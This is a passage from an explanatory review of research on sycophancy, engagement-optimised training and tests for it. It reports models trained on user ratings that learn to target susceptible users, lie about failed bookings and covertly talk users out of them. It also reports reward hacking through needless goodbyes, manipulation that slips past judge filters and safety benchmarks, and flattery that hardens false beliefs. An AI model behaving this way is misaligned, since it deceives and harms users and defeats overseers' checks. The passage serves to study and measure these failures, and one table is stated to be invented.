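- When the profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest, the model learned to target them even faster than before. The researchers suspect that calling someone gullible had made the safety-trained model more careful.
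- With no profile and only subtle differences between the opening messages, the model struggled to separate the groups in one exchange but managed it in two.
- When the openings were identical, so that only the user's later replies could give them away, 75% of conversations with susceptible users were harmful, against 20% of conversations with the others.

Weak clues about who is susceptible would probably be less useful to a model when susceptible users are rare. If harmful advice loses as much reward with other users as it gains with susceptible ones, it raises expected reward only when the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. When 2% of users are susceptible, a clue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else to meet that condition. When half are, any clue that is more common among them is enough. The profiles in the 2% experiment nearly stated who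 was susceptible, so the result shows that being rare doesn't protect users the model can identify, but not that the model could identify them from weak clues.

### Two remedies that backfired

Williams and colleagues' first remedy was to mix safety data into every round of training. They used two public datasets, including hh-rlhf, whose comparisons cover harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Even when this material made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have overestimated how much safer the model had become.

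The second remedy was a filter. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and vetoed harmful ones before the assistant could train on them. The researchers tried four versions:

1. The judge received a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour.
2. It received a list of principles to apply.
3. It rated harm from 1 to 5, and the filter removed anything above 2.
4. The training software used the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid, instead of discarding them.

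Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining the third with the fourth didn't add their benefits together.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival and had mentioned a worry about subtitles. When the booking software failed, the model said that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning the failure. A user would eventually discover that a booking didn't exist, but might never notice this kind of steering. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, Carroll compares this to "whack a mole" because removing one form of manipulation leaves room for another as long as the ratings still reward it.

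The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In the booking and advice settings, the judge often missed the subtler manipulation, even though in the booking setting it had access to the software's errors and its instructions gave hiding them as an example of deception. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by training on borderline ones that had passed. This was probably because the slightly more encouraging answers among those that remained still earned higher ratings, so training made the model more encouraging, and nothing in the data limited how far this went.

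### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues tested the trained models with three public tests. The first two came from Sharma and colleagues' work on sycophancy. One measures how much a user's opinion changes the model's accuracy on quiz questions. The other measures how much the model's feedback on a poem, argument or solution changes when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. The third test gives the model the start of a sentence and checks whether any of 25 completions is toxic. The table shows the scores from the 2025 conference version of Williams and colleagues' paper, with higher numbers meaning worse behaviour.

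| Model | Quiz answers | Feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Results from the two therapy models without safety data suggest one reason the tests failed. When every user was susceptible, the model became harmful in general, and two of its three scores rose. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model behaved harmfully only toward people whose profiles contained the relevant traits. The test questions come with no profile, so they don't trigger the harmful behaviour.

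The booking model scored exactly the same after training as before, and a missing trigger can't explain this because the model had learned to deceive everyone. It lied about software errors, and none of the tests covers anything similar. The learned behaviour also extended beyond the training examples. The model trained to give risky advice also lied about bookings when the researchers put it in that setting.

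Judge models could recognise the blatant cases when given conversations like those used in training. Usually only the developer has such conversations, so an outside tester with a public benchmark would struggle to find the problem. Live monitoring is the way to look for targeted harm after release.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers told them what to reward, so the 2% is an assumption and not an estimate of how many real people would give a thumbs-up for encouragement to steal. The researchers also concede that some settings were unrealistic, since real booking software doesn't always fail and risky choices don't always turn out well. They respond that their argument holds if even a few real users rate this way. That seems plausible for validation and for errors that users can't see, but less convincing for the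 advice setting, where the reward depends on a harmful act reliably improving someone's mood.

The simulated signal was also much cleaner than a real one. Every conversation got a rating, and training used only the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, whereas most real users never rate anything. The model was a small one from 2024, and in the main runs it had no separate reward for accuracy. Ratings are only one of several rewards for a current assistant, so it is hard to say how strong the effect would be there. Still, the experiments give good reason to think that ordinary training will teach a model to exploit bad ratings if they exist and the model can predict who will give them.

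Williams and colleagues note that the best-known real-world examples of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from companion apps, which are among the few products publicly known to optimise for user feedback. These examples are suggestive, but a few cases without a comparison group can't show that the training was responsible.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Better evidence comes from Meta, which has trained on real reactions and published the results. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can mark a message with a heart, or "love" reaction. Han and colleagues preferred hearts to thumbs-up partly because hearts better predicted which users would return. A 10-percentage-point rise in the share of a new user's first-day messages with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds that the user would still be active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

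About one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a classifier on a million examples to predict which messages would get one, then used its predictions as a reward for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. The heart reward had a weight of 0 in the baseline model, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. The researchers then compared the three models in live A/B tests, with at least a million prompts each.

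| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, the 28% increase amounts to about 280 more per million messages. The moderate version gained about 97 per million, with a confidence interval of 7 to 187. The paper's summary says that helpfulness and safety were maintained, but its measurements show that both fell. A company looking only at the reactions would have chosen the aggressive version.

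The growing number of goodbyes is a case of reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way its designers didn't intend. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive model began to say goodbye without reason, sometimes in every message to a user who was typing gibberish. The training design made this easier because each reward applied to its own set of prompts, so no helpfulness reward penalized needless goodbyes on the prompts scored by the heart classifier. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

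Other effects were closer to sycophancy. The models became more cheerful, and reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The classifier gave low scores to some justified refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped. It also distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual answers, so a warm but false answer could score as well as a warm, true one. Despite these flaws, the classifier predicted heart reactions very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the reaction rate in live tests.

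Han and colleagues didn't test whether the models agreed with more false beliefs or treated susceptible people differently. Their results support the claim that training a model on users' reactions makes it optimize for them at the expense of helpfulness, but they don't confirm that it targets susceptible people. However, the classifier read up to ten turns of conversation, so it could in principle have learned which people respond to which kinds of answer.

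A later Meta team decided against using such signals as a direct reward. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its purpose was openly to increase engagement. The team built models to predict several user signals, including whether a user would give a thumbs-up or reply within ten minutes. In a small study, these two predictions largely agreed with the main reward model, which had learned from trained annotators' choices. But the team found several ways in which reinforcement learning could exploit them:

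- Users tended to skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the signal favoured long answers over useful questions.
- They often gave it at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT, where thumbs data had also played a part.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict ratings by recognising the type of conversation instead of judging the answer.
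- The predictions also leaned too heavily on the user's mood in earlier turns.

A reward model trained on public users' conversations scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50–65%. A second reward model, trained on internal testers' conversations, scored them higher in only 43.7%. In the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team took the disagreement between the reward models as a sign that training had exploited flaws in the first one, and afterwards aimed to keep reward-model win rates below 65%. It used the thumbs-up and reply predictions only to help rank candidate answers, and the best answers became fine-tuning examples.

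This change removed users' reactions from the direct reward but not from the process as a whole. The annotators were choosing the more engaging answer, and each new version still went through a seven-day A/B test of engagement. Among other measures, Nie and colleagues tracked positive tone, which rose from about 45% to 60% of responses over the 15 versions, and preachiness, which fell. They list no measure of whether the characters agreed with false claims.

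## How an agreeable assistant changes its users

Meta's experiments show that users' reactions can change an assistant. In an approval loop, the assistant also changes its users, so the next ratings come from people whose opinions or expectations have shifted. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested the assistant's effect on users in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026).

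### How often models side with the user

Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 models with human advisers on 3,027 requests for personal advice. The human answers came from top-voted Reddit replies or professional columnists. A judge model classified every answer by whether it explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned, explicitly declined to endorse it, or did neither. Their main measure, the action endorsement rate, is the share of endorsements among the answers that took an explicit side.

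According to the abstract, the models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This figure is a gap in percentage points, though some press reports treat it as a relative increase. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the counts for each model in the preprint of the same title. People endorsed the user in 39.1% of the answers that took a side, while the models averaged 87.4% and ranged from 77.2% to 94.3%. The gap is about 48 points (the published figures vary between 47 and 50), and the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did.

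The rate leaves out most of the answers, because most took no explicit side. The preprint's counts also allow a comparison across all of them, here with each model weighted equally:

| | Human answers | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the user's action | 12% | 25% |
| Declined to endorse it | 19% | 3% |
| Took no explicit side | 69% | 72% |

The models still endorsed users about twice as often, but the bigger difference is how seldom they objected.

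Two harder tests used cases where endorsement is more clearly a mistake. The first used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked only posts where the community had decided that the poster had, so the human rate of siding with the poster was 0%. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The second test used 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. On average, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time, but individual models ranged from 22% to 71%, so language models don't inevitably endorse such acts this often. The tests ran between March and August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

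### What one conversation does

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then measured the effect on users. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the same Reddit forum. In one dispute, a man tells relatives about his wife's pregnancy while staying with a sister-in-law who miscarried three weeks earlier. Some participants read an AI-written reply that took their side, and the others read one that said they were in the wrong, as Reddit users had judged. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat their conduct as either justified or unjustified.

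Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing something about themselves. The table shows the average rating after an agreeing reply minus the average after a disapproving one.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
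|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. Among those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one.

Neither the tone of the reply nor its stated source significantly changed these judgements. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. A cooler tone or an "AI-generated" label is therefore unlikely to protect users. The agreeing assistant may influence people partly because it rarely raises the other person's point of view. In the live chats, it did so in fewer than 10% of its messages, far less often than the disapproving assistant.

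The study compared the agreeable assistant with one that took the opposite side, so it is less clear how much of the effect comes from agreement. The disapproving assistant may have caused some of the difference by talking people into an apology. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and explain that people often took neutral replies as mild approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral assistant, made by having a second model remove the validating language from each reply. In one experiment, 1,099 people each had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to the sycophantic assistant were no more likely to blame the other person than those who talked to the neutral one, and no worse at taking that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues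 measured different outcomes, so this result doesn't contradict theirs, but it suggests that agreement alone may have a smaller effect than the table implies.

Reddit commenters had judged the user to be in the wrong in the imagined disputes. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, which the researchers had deliberately kept ambiguous, so a participant who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for.

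### Why the ratings close the loop

Participants rated the quality of the agreeing replies 9 to 15% higher and trusted their source more. In the live chats, they were also 13% more inclined to use the agreeing assistant again for similar questions. In written comments, similar shares of participants described the agreeing assistant (7%) and the disapproving one (8%) as objective or unbiased.

This result connects the two halves of the loop. Training on approval makes agreement more common when agreeing answers earn higher ratings, and here people gave good ratings to the answers that left them surer of themselves and less willing to make amends. Someone who has just been convinced by an answer has no reason to rate it poorly. Much of the harm falls on a partner or friend, who doesn't get to rate the conversation.

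Ratings from real use show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to analyse more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The classifier flagged conversations that might distort the user's picture of reality, and those in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. All three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average.

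Users who had already acted on the assistant's advice or sent a message it had drafted gave ratings well below average, and many of them said in the same conversation that they regretted it. Users who had visibly adopted a false belief gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Feedback can therefore penalise harm that users notice before they rate, but not false beliefs they still hold.

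This evidence is observational. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated franker answers. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. The researchers separately tested a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, using 360 artificial prompts. Using it to select answers did not change the rate of such behaviour much. A reward built from several sources may therefore be less biased than users' ratings, but this one didn't correct the problem.

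When people can choose, many pick the agreeable assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabeled assistants (one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging) and then choose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

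### How a rational user can spiral

These experiments measure a single instance of influence, but a belief spiral takes many, with each confirmation making the user more likely to ask for another. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this process mathematically. The user in the model doesn't want flattery and weighs evidence without error, so any spiral must come from how the chatbot supplies evidence.

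The user is considering two hypotheses, for instance that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In the model they are safe, but the user starts at 50:50. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the hypotheses, at random but in proportion to their belief. Someone who is 60% sure of danger says "dangerous" 60% of the time.
2. The bot privately looks at two facts. Each may be reassuring or alarming.
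3. The bot reports one. An impartial bot picks at random and tells the truth. A sycophantic bot makes whichever claim best supports what the user just said, true or not.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot is impartial.

The facts are weak evidence. An alarming one turns up with probability 0.4 if vaccines are safe and 0.6 if they are dangerous. Suppose the user says "dangerous" in the first round and the bot answers with an alarming fact. Bayes' rule weighs each hypothesis by how well it predicted that fact:

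new belief in danger = (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 60%.

A second alarming fact raises the user's probability of danger from 60% to 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. Each alarming fact multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5, and each reassuring fact divides them by 1.5. Once the user has heard 12 more alarming facts than reassuring ones, the odds are about 130 to 1, which is above the 99% certainty at which Chandra and colleagues call the spiral catastrophic.

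The user's arithmetic is correct for facts picked at random, but they mistakenly apply it to a fact the bot picked to please them. "Ideal Bayesian" therefore describes only how this user handles evidence, not what they know about its source.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial bot, hardly any users became certain of a falsehood. With a bot that was sycophantic in every round, half of them did, while the other half became equally certain of the truth for equally bad reasons. Even a bot that was sycophantic in only one round in ten caused significantly more catastrophic spirals into false certainty than an impartial one. They also simulated a bot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users too, but fewer, so the harm comes partly from the feedback, not just from the falsehoods.

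### Truthful bots and forewarned users

Chandra and colleagues tested two obvious remedies in the model: stopping the bot from lying and telling users that it may be sycophantic. Both helped, but neither eliminated the problem.

A truthful sycophant can still choose which of two facts to mention. Since vaccines are safe in this model, each fact is alarming only 40% of the time, but at least one of the two is alarming 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). So a user who says "dangerous" hears an alarming fact in 64% of rounds. A user who says "safe" hears an alarming fact only when both are alarming, in 16% of rounds. A user at 50:50 is equally likely to say either, so the average is 40%, the same as with an impartial bot.

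But a user who happens to hear a few alarming facts early on says "dangerous" more often, and then hears more of them. If the bot selects facts in every round, alarming facts become more common than reassuring ones once the user's belief in danger passes about 71%. A user who starts at 50:50 passes that point after hearing three more alarming facts than reassuring ones. At these probabilities, if the conversation continued indefinitely, about 15% of users would eventually become 99% certain that vaccines are dangerous despite hearing only true statements, compared with under 1% for an impartial bot.

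A fact-checker that looks for false statements would miss this. It also fits the conversations that Sharma, McCain and colleagues flagged for distorting users' picture of reality, in which sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism and outright fabrication was rare.

The forewarned user knows how a sycophantic bot chooses its claims, but not how often it does so. They have to estimate that rate from the conversation while also estimating whether vaccines are safe. Catastrophic spirals became much rarer, but were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when the bot was sycophantic in 10 to 50% of rounds. Above that, the sycophancy was so obvious that the user disregarded the bot's claims. Oddly, when the remedies were combined, a truthful sycophantic bot did more damage to a forewarned user than a lying one. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting facts is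 harder to detect than making up claims.

A user who knows that an assistant may be sycophantic can still be misled by it. A mostly impartial assistant is worth listening to, and even a user who discounts its claims by the right amount will sometimes meet a run of claims that happen to mislead. The risk is small for this user because, if their picture of the assistant is correct, probability theory limits how often they can be 99% sure and wrong to about 1%, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy they think possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small rate affects many people when a product has hundreds of millions of users.

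Real users are probably more vulnerable than the model's forewarned user, since few could explain how a chatbot chooses its evidence. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose transcripts show that they came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but spiralled anyway. The model is too pessimistic in other ways, because its user hears only from the bot about a single question for 100 rounds, whereas most people also have friends, doctors and newspapers.

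### Tests of the mechanism on people

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a closely related mechanism on 557 people. They first proved that if a bot generates its examples from whatever hypothesis the user puts forward, the average belief across many rational users doesn't change, even though each user becomes more certain of the hypothesis they began with.

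Their experiment used a classic puzzle in which participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. A chatbot supplied a new sequence in each of two further rounds. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people's first guess is narrower, such as "goes up by two". A sequence like 8, 10, 12 fits both rules, so it can't show them that their guess is wrong. The researchers gave the chatbot, a version of GPT-5.1, five different sets of instructions.

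| How the chatbot chose or presented sequences | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| No special instructions, but told to be enthusiastic and validating | 11.8% |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

Participants did about as badly with the ordinary chatbot as with one instructed to confirm their guesses, and Batista and Griffiths report that the two chatbots inflated participants' confidence to a similar degree. The low score in the last row shows that an assistant can mislead users through its choice of examples even when it hasn't been told to flatter them.

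Contrary to prediction, sequences that contradicted the guess did not do significantly better than sequences that confirmed it. The random-sequence condition also lost the most participants before the final confidence rating (16%, against 2% with confirming sequences), which makes comparisons of confidence less reliable. A number puzzle that takes about five minutes is also very different from a belief that someone cares about.

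The closest evidence on beliefs that people do care about comes from chat logs. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed conversations in which users had expressed delusions, many of them that the chatbot was sentient or that the user had made it sentient. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs significantly better than one with no influence from chatbot to user. This supports the idea of a feedback loop, but only among people who had already run into trouble. The study can't show how many others said similar things to a chatbot and came to no harm.

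Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Playing games with knowledge*, tried interventions on the spiral model, but they kept a simulated user even when they replaced the bot with GPT-4o. PRISM-X found that simulated users can react to sycophancy in the opposite way to real ones.

### Weeks of use

Spirals and dependence take time to develop, so single-session experiments provide little evidence about either. The best longer test is a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues. They assigned 1,364 people, representative of US adults by age, gender and ethnicity, to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters. The prompts described possibly unwise behavior, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, where agreement could do harm.

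People with the sycophantic assistant still preferred advice from friends and family to the assistant's, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than the neutral group did. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70). Both effects are about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the satisfaction measure was exploratory. The effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties or high prior trust in AI.

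The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly in time spent with other people, intellectual humility or emotional well-being. The sycophantic assistant also did not make people rate themselves more favourably than the average person. That contrasts with an earlier experiment by Rathje and colleagues, which Batista and Griffiths describe, where brief conversations with a sycophantic AI raised people's opinions of themselves and made their attitudes more extreme.

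The result most relevant to belief spirals was also null. People who talked to the sycophantic assistant felt no more certain of their views than those who talked to the neutral one, and their certainty did not grow over the three weeks. This counts against the idea that ordinary use steadily hardens people's opinions. But participants could pick from 16 topics, and the assistant remembered nothing between sessions, so no single belief had much chance to strengthen from one session to the next. The study did not test whether a spiral could develop in one long conversation or with an assistant that has memory.

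There is limited evidence that agreeable assistants make users dependent. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would use the assistant again, and Ibrahim and colleagues paid participants to return, so neither study shows that agreement makes people use an assistant more of their own accord. In a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues, described in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the assigned conditions had no significant effect. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Heavy use may have caused this, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more.

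### What is known about clinical delusions

Some people have developed dangerous false beliefs during long exchanges with chatbots that kept confirming them. Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice and cut ties with his family. Chandra and colleagues cite the Human Line Project's count of almost 300 such cases and press reports linking serious ones to at least 14 deaths.

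These are collected reports rather than a survey, so they don't show how often this happens. Sharma, McCain and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in a thousand Claude conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Their estimate relies on a classifier's judgement of how a conversation might affect the user, not on a diagnosis. Because one person can have many conversations, it also isn't the share of users affected.

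The reports also don't establish how often the chatbot caused the psychosis. Someone in the early stages of a psychotic illness may talk to a chatbot for hours because of the illness, and the chatbot's agreement may then make the illness worse, bring it on sooner or make little difference. The experiments can't separate these possibilities, because none of them measured psychosis, and no researcher could ethically try to induce it. For a better answer, researchers would need to compare the medical records and chat logs of people who became ill with those of people who used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well.

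## Testing a model for sycophancy before release

A developer can measure how readily a model agrees with users before releasing it, even though it can't know in advance which users that agreement will harm. An audit of the reward gap only predicts where training will favour agreement, so the developer also needs to test the finished model. The basic method is to ask the same question several times, changing only what the user seems to believe, and see whether the answer changes.

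### Choosing what to test

A model can pass one sycophancy test and fail another, so the tester first has to decide which behaviour matters. Two well-known benchmarks (standard sets of test prompts) cover different behaviours. SycEval (Fanous and colleagues, 2025) disputes a model's answers to questions that have a reference answer and counts how often the model changes them. ELEPHANT, by Cheng and other colleagues, uses requests for advice and compares the model's responses with human answers. It measures whether the model validates the user, avoids being direct, accepts the user's framing of the problem, and endorses the user's conduct.

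Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. Some of this difference may come from testing different versions of Gemini, but the benchmarks also test different things. Similarly, OpenAI reported that it had reduced sycophancy in GPT-5, but the model's advice still showed substantial sycophancy on ELEPHANT.

The review of 70 papers by Ye and colleagues traces how the definition of sycophancy widened. Early studies tested whether a model agreed with a claim that the researchers could check. Later ones added opinions, then the user's feelings and self-image, but tests for these newer kinds are less common. Of the 70 papers, 44 cover explicit agreement with a factual error, 16 cover slanted framing or selective evidence on matters of opinion, only five cover softening an answer to protect the user's feelings, and one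 covers quietly lowering standards for the user. A developer who picks an existing test will therefore probably get one for factual agreement, which companies already train against.

The choice of tests should depend on the product. In a coding tool, the worst failure may be giving up a correct diagnosis because the programmer objects. People also bring a general assistant their quarrels, business plans and poems, so it needs several tests, each with its own score. An average could hide that a model is very sycophantic about quarrels if it holds firm on factual questions such as dates.

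### Four ways to ask

The prompts in a set should be identical except for the user's view. To test a question about when the Berlin Wall fell, the tester can write a plain version with no opinion, one in which the user thinks it was 1987, and one in which the user thinks it was 1989. If the model gets the plain version right, any extra errors in the 1987 version come from the user's belief. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the tester should run each version several times.

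Most tests use one of four formats:

| Format | What the tester does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | Puts the user's view in the question | Models that hold firm at first and give way later |
| "Are you sure?" | Objects after the model has answered | Whether a change of answer was caving or an honest correction, unless the tester knows the truth |
| Flipped viewpoint | Asks again as someone with the opposite view | Models that give both users the same bad answer |
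| Moral judgement | Describes conduct that other people have condemned | Flattery that stops short of endorsing the conduct |

Testers can flip the viewpoint of a prompt to detect sycophancy even when nobody can say what the right answer is. For example, they can give the model the same facts about a deposit dispute, once as the landlord and once as the tenant. If the model tells both that they are in the right, it is agreeing with whoever is asking.

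Moral-judgement tests need an outside verdict to compare with the model's. ELEPHANT takes some of its cases from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used in their study of advice, where readers judge the poster's behaviour. Those readers hear only one side and may not be representative of other people, so a model that disagrees with them in a single case isn't necessarily wrong. If it sides with the poster far more often than they do, that is stronger evidence of sycophancy.

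### What pushback measures

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 tests of the pushback format on 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. In each test, they replayed a question, an answer (usually the model's own) and one line from the user, then asked the model to answer again. A matched control omitted only the user's line.

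The control matters because models sometimes change their answers without any pressure. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time. A test without a control would have counted those changes as sycophancy.

In some tests the user asserted the opposite answer, and in others the user disputed the model's answer without offering another. On 240 short moral scenarios, a model's rank under one kind of pushback was almost unrelated to its rank under the other, with an average rank correlation of −0.01. The table shows how many percentage points more often four of the models changed their verdict under pushback than in the control.

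| Model | User is fairly confident of the opposite view | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

The right-hand column fits Anthropic's report that Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet 5 does much worse in the left-hand column. Huang and Zhang didn't treat any verdict on the moral scenarios as correct, so neither column measures errors. Both models also ran without visible reasoning. Still, a company that tested with only one kind of pushback could release a model that had become easier to sway with the other.

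A score also depends on how hard the questions are. Huang and Zhang first had each model answer every moral question 21 times to see how settled its view was. A fairly confident user moved the models about 40 points more on questions where their answers were divided than on those where all 21 agreed. For Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on the ten questions where it was most divided, compared with 25.5 overall. Opus 5 didn't move, even on questions where its answers had been divided. Adding easy questions to a test will therefore make most models look firmer, and a comparison between releases is only fair if the mix of easy and hard questions stays the same.

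The form of the answer can also distort the result. Under pressure, several models became more likely to answer "no", whether the question was "was this wrong?" or "was this acceptable?", even though "no" means opposite things in the two cases. For Sonnet 4.6, the effect was enough to shift the result of a test with only one phrasing by about 13 points. Using both phrasings cancels some of this effect. Huang and Zhang preferred to let the model reply freely and finish with a fixed line stating its verdict.

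### Checking the judge

A simple program can score an answer's final line if its format is fixed. Checking for sycophantic praise, framing or omissions requires reading the answer, and developers usually use a judge model to do this for thousands of answers. Before trusting the judge, the developer should have people label a few hundred of the same answers without seeing its verdicts, then count separately the sycophantic answers it missed and the acceptable ones it flagged.

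Both kinds of error affect comparisons between releases. Suppose a judge catches 90% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If the old model is sycophantic 10% of the time, the judge will report 0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 90 = 13.5%. If the new model has halved the true rate to 5%, the judge will report 9.25%, so a fall of one half looks like a fall of less than a third. When the error rates are known, the developer can correct for them:

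true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

For the old model this gives (13.5 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 10%. The correction works only if the judge makes the same errors on both models' answers, and it may not if the newer model flatters more subtly.

Judge models also tend to prefer their own writing. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 well-known findings about language models, and this preference was one of only three that had grown stronger. A developer that uses its own model as the judge should at least repeat the grading with another company's model.

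The human labels need checking too. In the expert survey by Ye and colleagues, averaging all the experts' ratings raised reliability from 0.18 to 0.96. By the standard formula for pooling raters, averaging five experts' ratings would give a reliability of about 0.53, and reaching 0.8 would take 18 experts. The experts rated general descriptions, each using their own idea of sycophancy. People who apply a written rule, such as the three conditions from Li and colleagues, to actual answers should agree more often, but the developer ought to measure their agreement.

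### Cases where the user is right

A test made up entirely of mistaken users rewards disagreement. At least half the cases should therefore have a user who is right, so that the model ought to agree. Suppose a developer writes 100 questions in which the user states a false belief and 100 in which the user states a true one, and every answer either confirms the belief or rejects it. Two figures summarise the result:

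- **Discrimination** is the percentage of false beliefs rejected plus the percentage of true beliefs confirmed, minus 100. It is 100 for a perfect model and 0 for one whose answer doesn't depend on whether the user is right.
- **Lean** is the percentage of false beliefs confirmed minus the percentage of true beliefs rejected. A positive lean means too much agreement and a negative one too much disagreement.

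The scores in this table are invented.

| Model | False beliefs rejected | True beliefs confirmed | Discrimination | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0% | 100% | 0 | +100 |
| Always disagrees | 100% | 0% | 0 | −100 |
| Previous release | 80% | 98% | 78 | +18 |
| New candidate | 94% | 81% | 75 | −13 |

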